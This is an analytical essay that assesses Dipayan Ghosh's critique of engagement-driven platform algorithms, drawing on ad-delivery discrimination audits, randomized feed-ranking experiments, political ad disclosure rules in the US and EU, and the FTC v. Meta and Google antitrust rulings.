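Ghosh thinks the Russians took advantage of a system that promotes a false post as readily as a true one if it holds people's attention. His wider argument about this system does not depend on whether the Russians succeeded. He calls the principle behind it the "commercialization of decisions". In *Hitting the Books*, a book excerpt on the technology site Engadget, he explains that every inference about a user, every ranked post and every targeted advertisement affects a company's income, so the company trains its algorithms to make the most profitable choice.

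In *The Commercialization of Decision-Making*, a 2019 paper that contains much of the same text, Ghosh explains how this might work on YouTube. Engineers describe each user by a set of features, such as how often they visit, which channels they subscribe to and what they have watched. People may sort a first batch of users into classes by hand. A model then learns rules from that batch and uses them to classify everyone else and recommend videos. If a user stops watching, the recommendation counts as a mistake and the model adjusts. The model will recommend flat-earth videos if they keep enough people watching, even if nobody at YouTube wants people to believe them.

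This is a good explanation of how a company can spread falsehoods without meaning to, but Ghosh exaggerates when he says that companies train these systems only to maximise profit. His 2022 review describes software that companies train to find disinformation. He could reply that they do this for profit too, because scandals are bad for business. That may be true, but if every possible decision counts as commercial, the theory no longer predicts which posts will spread.

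Ghosh's main evidence that falsehood is profitable is a study by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, who found that false news travelled faster and further than true news on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. But Twitter showed posts mostly in chronological order until 2016, so for most of that period false stories spread because users chose to retweet them, with little help from a ranking algorithm. The Russian posts also spread largely through retweets, which by election day accounted for 75–80% of the exposures to foreign influence accounts that Eady and colleagues recorded.

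### Discrimination without intent

Ghosh applies the same idea to discrimination. A company may exclude race from its model, but the model can find a combination of other facts, such as a person's name and where they live, that closely predicts race. The company's engineers may never notice. In an example from his 2019 paper, people in a certain zip code earn little on average, so a model predicts that they will rarely click on advertisements and stops showing them certain offers. If one of those offers is for housing, the company has in effect kept the neighbourhood from hearing about it.

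American law distinguishes between disparate treatment, which means deliberately treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, and disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral does more harm to a protected group. Algorithms mostly raise the problem of disparate impact. A company can defend itself by showing a legitimate business reason for the rule. The law covers only certain areas, including housing, employment and credit, and generally does not cover who sees a political message or a good investment offer.

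Ghosh uses the word "discriminate" loosely when he writes that machines are "discriminatory by design" because a model's purpose is to tell people apart. A model that tells sports fans from opera fans discriminates only in the statistical sense. Showing that a particular distinction harms a protected group is more difficult. Ghosh told Fitch that companies treat their filtering as proprietary, so regulators and civil-rights groups can rarely prove when and where discrimination took place. In early 2019 a change to Facebook's code also blocked three outside projects, including one by the news organisation ProPublica, from collecting the political advertisements that users saw.

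Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues studied Facebook's ad delivery despite the company's secrecy in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019). They bought job advertisements on Facebook, gave them all the same target audience, and looked at who received them. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and those for taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. Facebook does not tell advertisers the race of the people they reach, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records, which list race, to build audiences in which a person's region revealed their race. They also ran advertisements with images too faint for people to see but still detectable by software. Facebook still delivered these unevenly, so its software must have been using the image itself to predict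 who would respond.

A few weeks before the researchers published, Facebook had agreed in a settlement with civil-rights groups to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, sex or zip code. The audit suggested that this would not be enough, because the skew arose after advertisers had made their choices. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development had just brought a charge against Facebook that covered delivery as well as targeting.

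That charge led to a Justice Department lawsuit, which Meta settled in June 2022. Meta paid $115,054, the largest penalty the housing law allowed. It also agreed to build a system that compares the sex and estimated race of the people who see a housing advertisement with those of the people who were eligible to see it, and corrects the difference. Meta said it would do the same for jobs and credit. The agreement was due to run until June 2026.

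The case strongly supports Ghosh's account of discrimination. The remedy, though, put a limit on results in an area where civil-rights law already applied, and it did not require Meta to publish its algorithm.

### Experiments on feeds

Ghosh also blames ranking for political polarisation. Researchers have tested this by changing the feeds of randomly chosen people, which gives much better evidence than the testimony in his first chapter.

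In the largest test, run with Meta's cooperation around the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months and compared them with users who kept the usual ranking (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, 2023). The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, so Ghosh is right that ranking holds attention. But they did not become significantly less polarised, and their political knowledge did not change.

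The content of the feeds did change, in ways that partly contradict Ghosh. On Facebook the chronological feed had fewer uncivil posts, which fits his argument, but on both platforms it had more material from untrustworthy sources. Ghosh usually treats hateful and false posts as one problem with one cause, but in this experiment the company's ranking seems to have had opposite effects on them. However, Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so its ranking may have shown users less misinformation than usual.

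During the 2024 campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested a narrower change, which they describe in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025). Their browser extension used a language model to find posts on X expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For ten days it moved such posts down in some people's feeds and up in others'. The 1,256 participants rated the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer of these posts made their ratings about 2 points warmer, and seeing more made them about 2 points colder. The researchers compare this to about three years of change in the American public, but the effect is small and they measured it over a short time.

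The newest trial helps to explain why the Meta experiment found nothing. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had little effect on their views, as on Facebook. But users moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Trump unacceptable. They did not become measurably more polarised or change their party.

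The difference probably arose because the ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, especially conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking stopped. If something similar happened on Facebook, its users had already built their networks under the algorithm by 2020, and three months without it could not undo that. But the people who moved to the ranked feed on X had previously chosen the chronological one, so they may not be typical.

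The experiments support a more modest claim than Ghosh's. Ranking affects how long people stay, which accounts they follow and, to some extent, what they think, but the effects depend on what the company promotes. X's ranking moved opinion to the right and, according to Nature Asia, pushed down posts from traditional news outlets. Ghosh's theory allows only for a profit motive, but the trial cannot show whether X promoted certain posts because they earned more or because its owner, Elon Musk, preferred them.

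### Disclosing who paid for an advertisement

Ghosh's remedy begins with political advertising. American broadcasters have long had to say who paid for a political advertisement, but in 2014 the Federal Election Commission (FEC) accepted that online ones were too small to carry the notice. The Honest Ads Act, introduced in the Senate in October 2017, would have ended this exception. Ghosh and Scott supported it but wanted more, as the table shows. The European column combines the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms in general, with a 2024 regulation on political advertising.

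| | Ghosh and Scott | Honest Ads Act | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the advertisement | Large label with the sponsor, its donors, the spending and why this user is seeing it | Who paid | Label with the sponsor, and a notice giving the spending and the targeting used |
| Public archive | Eventually all advertisements, above a low spending threshold | Political advertisements, with price, buyer and intended audience | All advertisements on the largest platforms |
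| Foreign buyers | Platforms verify who is buying | Reasonable efforts to keep them out | Non-EU sponsors barred for three months before a vote |
| Targeting | No limit in this part of the plan | No limit | Separate consent for political use; no profiling by traits such as religion or political opinion |

Ghosh and Scott thought such rules could have exposed the Russian advertisements before anyone saw them. Identity checks might well have worked, because the buyers paid in rubles. But no advertising rule would have applied to the agency's unpaid posts, which made up most of what it published.

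They also warned that a database few voters ever looked at would be a failure. That is a demanding test, since most of the transparency measures introduced since then are databases. Databases still help journalists and researchers, particularly if they record who received an advertisement as well as whom the buyer wanted to reach. The Honest Ads Act requires only a description of the intended audience, so its records would not have revealed the skew in delivery that Ali and colleagues found. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Standard for Universal Digital Ad Transparency* proposes disclosing delivery as well, for every advertisement on the major platforms.

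The Act had not become law by the end of 2025. Public Knowledge's *Alternative Frameworks for Algorithmic Accountability* (2022) still listed it among legislative proposals. Since March 2023, the FEC has required many online political advertisements to carry a notice of who paid for them. The rule does not create a public archive, though Meta and Google voluntarily run their own in the US. It also generally excludes issue advertisements that do not urge people to vote for or against a candidate, and many of the Russian advertisements were of this kind.

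Ghosh and Scott expected disclosure rules to survive a constitutional challenge. But in 2019 a federal appeals court blocked Maryland from enforcing its online advertising law against a group of newspapers, holding that the state could not force them to publish and keep records of the ads. The court did not decide whether the same reasoning would apply to Facebook.

Google and Meta responded to the new EU regulation by withdrawing from political advertising there. Google announced its decision in November 2024 and Meta in July 2025, before the regulation took full effect that October. Both said the rules were too broad or uncertain to apply. Ghosh and Scott had predicted that the companies would extend American disclosure rules to the rest of the world, because technology companies like to keep their products consistent. They did not consider that a company might stop carrying political advertisements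 instead.

Meta could afford to stop selling political advertisements in Europe. Mark Zuckerberg had estimated in 2019 that politicians' advertisements would bring in less than 0.5% of Facebook's revenue the following year. European parties can still post on Facebook and Instagram, but they can no longer pay to reach people who do not follow them, which probably hurts new parties most. Meta still ranks unpaid posts as it did before. A rule that covers only political advertising therefore leaves in place nearly all of the business model Ghosh objects to.

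### Disclosing data and algorithms

The other two parts of the remedy come closer to that model. The privacy law Ghosh proposes would let users see the data a company holds on them, and he told Brookings that they should also see how the company uses it "for or against" them. The GDPR already gives Europeans a right to much of this. In his 2019 paper he also asks for a "radical" transparency that would let the public, or at least regulators and nonprofit groups, see what goes into an algorithm and what results it produces. He expects companies to resist because the results might embarrass them and competitors could copy their methods.

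Ghosh and Scott wanted expert auditors to examine the data a company uses to train its algorithms and to run controlled experiments on the results, because they did not think reading the code would be enough. They knew that audits can fail, as Facebook's privacy audits had. Ghosh adds that auditors tend to grow friendly with the companies they inspect.

The Digital Services Act contains much of this programme. The largest platforms must explain the main factors in their rankings, offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, assess the risks their services pose to elections and pay for a yearly independent audit. They must also give approved researchers access to data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its advertising archive left out basic facts such as who had paid, and partly because it obstructed researchers. No US federal law requires any of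 this.

The experiments suggest that requiring platforms to offer a feed without profiling may not do much for people who have used a ranked one for years, since switching the ranking off changed few opinions on Facebook or X. Requiring access for researchers looks more valuable. Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023, but Gauthier and colleagues, who ran their trial a few months later, still needed thousands of volunteers to find out how the ranking affected people's opinions.

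## Facebook as a natural monopoly and the competition proposals

Ghosh thinks that Facebook is a monopoly and that, in one respect, it ought to be. "It makes sense to have only one Facebook," he told Fitch, just as it makes sense to have one electric grid. So he does not begin by asking the government to break the company up. He wants it to accept Facebook's dominance for now and limit what the company can do with it. His argument has four steps:

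1. One or two companies dominate each part of the consumer internet, such as Facebook in social media, Google in search and Amazon in online shopping.
2. Their dominance harms the public.
3. The dominance comes from network effects, which make each of these markets a natural monopoly.
4. The government should therefore do what it once did with railways, electricity and telephones, and regulate the monopoly heavily.

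Facebook can ignore the demand for a less abusive, more private network because it holds back potential rivals. Without competition, it can also take as much of its users' attention and data as it likes, which Ghosh compares to a monopolist's inflated price. Facebook also harms innovation by buying or copying companies that might have overtaken it. It paid $1 billion for Instagram in 2012 and $19 billion for WhatsApp, according to MediaPost's *FTC Petitions Appeals Court To Revive Monopoly Charge Against Meta*.

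Those purchases make it harder to call Facebook's monopoly "natural". If Facebook had to spend $20 billion on two young companies to protect its position, its dominance may owe much to acquisitions that regulators allowed. Sanjukta Paul's objection that the law helped create Facebook's power is strongest on this point.

### What a network effect is worth

The usual way to picture a network effect is to count the pairs of people who could contact each other. A network of n users has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 100 users can form 4,950. If a government split them into two separate networks of 50, each would have 1,225 pairs, or 2,450 in all. The other 2,500 pairs, about half the original total, would disappear because they link people now on different networks, even though nobody had left and the software was the same. This loss of connections is the main reason Ghosh does not put break-ups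 first.

Ghosh was wrong to tell Fitch that a platform's value "exponentially increases" as users join. The number of pairs of users grows roughly with the square of the number of users, so doubling a network from 100 to 200 users raises the number of pairs about fourfold, from 4,950 to 19,900. Exponential growth is far faster. If each new user raised the value by 10%, the second hundred users would multiply it nearly 14,000 times.

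Even the square probably overstates a network's value, since most people on Facebook will never want to contact each other. The mathematicians Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly suggested that the value grows more like n log n. By that formula, splitting the 100 users into two equal networks loses only about 15% of the value. A 15% loss makes a much weaker case for a single network than a 50% loss, and Ghosh doesn't say which figure is closer to the truth.

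The example also assumes that each person uses only one network, but many people have accounts on several. If all 100 people join both networks, every pair can still connect on either one. The break-up under discussion would separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Facebook and let each keep its own users. No one has seriously proposed dividing Facebook's users in half. The technology analyst Benedict Evans has a better objection to that plan. He argues that selling Instagram or YouTube changes who owns the network without giving it a new competitor.

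### Portability, interoperability and utility duties

Ghosh proposes data portability, interoperability and, most important to him, regulators strong enough to deal with monopolies. He leaves open the possibility of breaking up the companies "somewhere down the line".

Portability lets users take their data to another service, but this is of limited help because a person who moves ten years of photographs to a new network still finds none of their friends there. Interoperability addresses that problem by letting people on different services communicate. In the example, linking the two networks of 50 restores all 2,500 missing pairs. Telephone networks already work this way. After the US government broke up AT&T in 1984, customers of the separate companies could still call one another, so one of Ghosh's precedents shows that several owners can share a network.

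Ghosh's plan has an unresolved tension. A government that regulates a natural monopoly has given up on competition in that market, but portability and interoperability are meant to create it. Regulators could reconcile the two by treating the connections between people as the utility and letting companies compete to offer the apps and feeds built on top. Ghosh doesn't say this explicitly, but it would fit his view that a user's feed should serve the user.

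Europe's Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp and Messenger to connect with rival messaging services that ask for it, but the requirement does not cover social networks. Signal, one of the best-known rivals, declined because it thought its users' privacy would suffer. That worry is reasonable, since Kogan's quiz app obtained its data through a channel that Facebook had opened to outside developers. Anyone designing a system that lets people move their contacts to another service must decide what those contacts have agreed to.

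The utility duties are the vaguest part. Regulators of electricity or railways spend much of their time on prices, but Facebook charges its users nothing. Ghosh told Fitch that the "tax rate" might not need to be as high as for other utilities, and that his whole programme would cut profit margins without destroying the business model. If data take the place of a price, the obvious equivalent of a price cap is a limit on data collection, which his proposed privacy law would already provide.

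### *FTC v. Meta*

In December 2020, six months after the book came out, the FTC sued Facebook for illegally keeping a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp, two deals the agency had cleared. Judge James Boasberg held a six-week trial in 2025 and ruled for Meta that November. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) is the most thorough public test so far of Ghosh's claim that Facebook's market is concentrated.

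Nearly everything depended on which apps belonged in the market.

| Who defined it | Apps in the market | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosh, 2020 | "Social media", with Instagram and YouTube in markets of their own | Facebook: over 90% |
| FTC | Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and the little-used MeWe | Meta: a monopoly since 2011, the FTC alleged |
| Boasberg | The FTC's four, plus TikTok and YouTube | Meta: about 30% of users' time |
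| Boasberg's fallback | The same, without YouTube | Meta: 54% of time, 59% of monthly users, 62% of daily users |

Ghosh conceded to Fitch that Facebook's share might fall below 50% if the market included Snapchat, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok, but he thought it obvious that people go to Facebook and YouTube for different purposes. His categories are so narrow, however, that they weaken his own side's case. If Instagram is in a separate image-sharing market, Facebook did not buy a direct competitor when it bought Instagram, though it may have bought a future one.

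Courts usually settle the question by asking whether one company that owned all the products in a proposed market could profit by raising the price by about 5%, rather than by asking what each product is for. For free apps, this means making them about 5% worse than they would be under competition, for instance by adding advertisements. If enough users would leave for TikTok to make that unprofitable, TikTok belongs in the market.

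Boasberg put most weight on an experiment by Meta's expert, the economist John List. List tracked 6,000 people's phones and paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. They cut their time by about two-thirds. Compared with what their earlier habits would suggest, those who gave up Facebook time turned to Instagram at 4 times the expected rate, TikTok at 2.7, YouTube at 2.1 and Snapchat at 1.9. The FTC considered Snapchat a direct competitor but left out TikTok and YouTube, which both had higher rates.

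Bans and technical failures gave similar results.

| Event | What users did |
|---|---|
| YouTube fails for 90 minutes, 2018 | Time on Facebook rose 7% |
| India bans TikTok, 2020 | After nine months, time on Facebook was up more than 60% and on Instagram 150%, against no change and about 25% in a comparison built from other countries |
| Meta's apps fail for several hours, October 2021 | TikTok gained most, then YouTube; Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok |
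| TikTok goes offline in the US for about half a day, January 2025 | Instagram use rose 58–72% and Facebook use 10–12% |

None of this evidence applies the 5% test directly, as Boasberg acknowledged. Four dollars an hour is a large price, and an outage removes the product altogether. But the FTC offered no measurements to counter Meta's. The 2021 outage is particularly awkward for the agency because Meta's short-video feature, Reels, was still new, and people who had lost a feed with far more of their friends' posts still went to TikTok.

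By 2025 that feed had largely gone. Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at content from friends. They spent most of the rest on videos from strangers, chosen by an algorithm. This change weakens Ghosh's natural-monopoly argument as well as his market-share figure. TikTok arrived in the US in 2018 without knowing who anyone's friends were, and by 2025 it had more than 170 million monthly users there. A newcomer could not have done that if the connections among Facebook's users were as strong a barrier as he believed. TikTok also benefits from scale, since more viewers attract more video-makers and supply more data for its recommendations, but those advantages did not stop Meta from building a successful imitation.

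Ghosh told Fitch that he did not expect new apps to take Facebook's share. The timing was unlucky, as a document prepared for Meta's board reported that use of its apps in the first half of 2020 was 5% below expectations, partly because of TikTok. The document also forecast a loss of $3 billion in advertising revenue.

### What Ghosh could still say

Boasberg held that the FTC can obtain an injunction only against a current or imminent violation, so it had to prove that Meta has a monopoly now. He allowed that a separate market for apps that connect friends may have existed in 2020. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Meta Victory in FTC Case* notes that the ruling applies regardless of any power Meta had when it made its purchases. Ghosh may therefore have been right about the market when he wrote, although he would still need to explain how he calculated his figure of 90%.

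Ghosh could also object to measuring the market by time spent. Boasberg rejected the FTC's claim that Meta had let its apps get worse, partly because people with access to Reels spent almost 50% more time on Instagram. He concluded that Meta was giving its customers what they want. For Ghosh, extra time results from designing a product to be hard to put down, and is little evidence that people are better off. This is a good reply on the question of harm but a weaker one on market definition, because two compulsive apps can still compete for the same person's time.

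The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also did not examine whether Meta has too much power over private messaging. It found that friends now share things mainly through private messages, but both sides agreed that WhatsApp was outside the market in dispute. Ghosh had argued separately that Facebook dominates internet messaging in the US through WhatsApp and Messenger. If friends have moved from the feed to private messages, that may now be the more important claim, though ordinary texting and Apple's messaging service make it far from certain.

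Ghosh's account of how monopoly does harm has held up less well. He expected competition to produce a calmer, more private network. But the strong competitor that arrived had much the same business model, and Meta responded by filling its apps with recommended video, spending about $4 billion on Reels in 2024. Competition made Facebook better at holding attention. That fits his claim that the business model is the root problem, but it also means the harm would continue without the monopoly.

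The same trial produced evidence on how much users mind advertising. Facebook users who saw no advertisements spent only 7% more time there, and fewer than 0.01% of users bought Meta's ad-free subscription in Europe. Boasberg inferred that advertisements do users little harm. But Ghosh's complaint is mainly about data, while the FTC's case on price was mainly about the number of advertisements. A separate lawsuit is closer to his theory. The Facebook users who brought it allege that the company's monopoly let it take their data without compensation, and in June they were asking an appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims* (2026).

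The FTC announced in January that it would appeal, as Bloomberg Government's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026) reported. The agency argues that it needed to prove a monopoly only as of the date it sued, and that TikTok does not meaningfully serve people who want to share with friends and family. If the appeals court accepts the argument about dates, TikTok's growth since 2020 will matter much less. The court had not scheduled oral argument by 27 August, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta. The FTC was still pursuing the appeal in October.

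### The Google cases

Ghosh's approach has done better against Google. Two federal judges have found that Google illegally monopolised online search and advertising markets, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* notes. In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta put Google's share at about 90%, and the market looks much like the one Ghosh had in mind. Mehta could also examine Google's payments to Apple and others to make its search engine the default, which were easier to judge than an old acquisition.

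In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he barred exclusive distribution deals and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. The ruling is close to Ghosh's preference for leaving the company whole while opening up what it controls. Both sides appealed, and in October they asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. In the advertising case, the two sides disagreed over whether to break Google up or open it up. The Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its ad exchange, and Google offered to make the exchange work better with rivals' software.

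### Utility regulation without a monopoly

Two months after the book, Ghosh published a version of the utility argument that can survive the Meta ruling. Simons and Ghosh (2020), in *Utilities for Democracy*, decline to take a firm position on whether Facebook and Google are natural monopolies. They say it does not matter. (Josh Simons was then a visiting researcher on Facebook's Responsible AI team, which the paper discloses.)

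Simons and Ghosh go back to *Munn v. Illinois*, an 1877 case in which the Supreme Court let Illinois regulate what grain warehouses charged because those businesses were "affected with a public interest". Reformers applied the idea widely in the early twentieth century, and in 1926 the economist John Maurice Clark listed electricity, radio and public health among the activities it covered. Simons and Ghosh argue that Facebook and Google qualify because their algorithms determine which news people see and how they debate it. Such companies would owe the public equal access, non-discrimination, safety and privacy, and would have to explain the principles behind their algorithms. Citizens would get some say in how those algorithms work.

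Simons and Ghosh treat antitrust as a complement to their other proposals. They warned that it would be hard to define Facebook's market in an antitrust case, as it proved to be in the Meta case. They proposed that when a dominant internet company is the buyer, regulators presume the merger harmful unless the company can show otherwise. The Meta case is a good argument for that rule, because a court reviewing a purchase thirteen years later has to guess what would have happened without it, and by then the market may have changed completely.

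Dropping the natural-monopoly claim strengthens the argument but makes it harder to say where utility regulation should stop. Newspapers and television channels also shape public debate, and few Americans would want a regulator supervising their editorial choices. Simons and Ghosh themselves compare Facebook's ranking to an editor choosing what to put at the top of the page. That comparison now helps the companies, because in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) a majority of the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform's choices about which posts to include in a feed, and in what order, can be protected expression much like an editor's.

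The legal scholars Sabeel Rahman and Zephyr Teachout offer a way around part of this problem. They also want to treat the platforms as utilities, but would use the law against the platforms' source of revenue, including by banning targeted advertising. This remedy is more drastic than Ghosh's, and more direct if the business model is to blame. Simons and Ghosh would instead change how the advertising works, for instance by stopping a model from showing women ads for lower-paid jobs because women have tended to click on them. Such a duty would be easier to defend legally than a duty to rank news differently, because employment law already forbids much of the discrimination involved.
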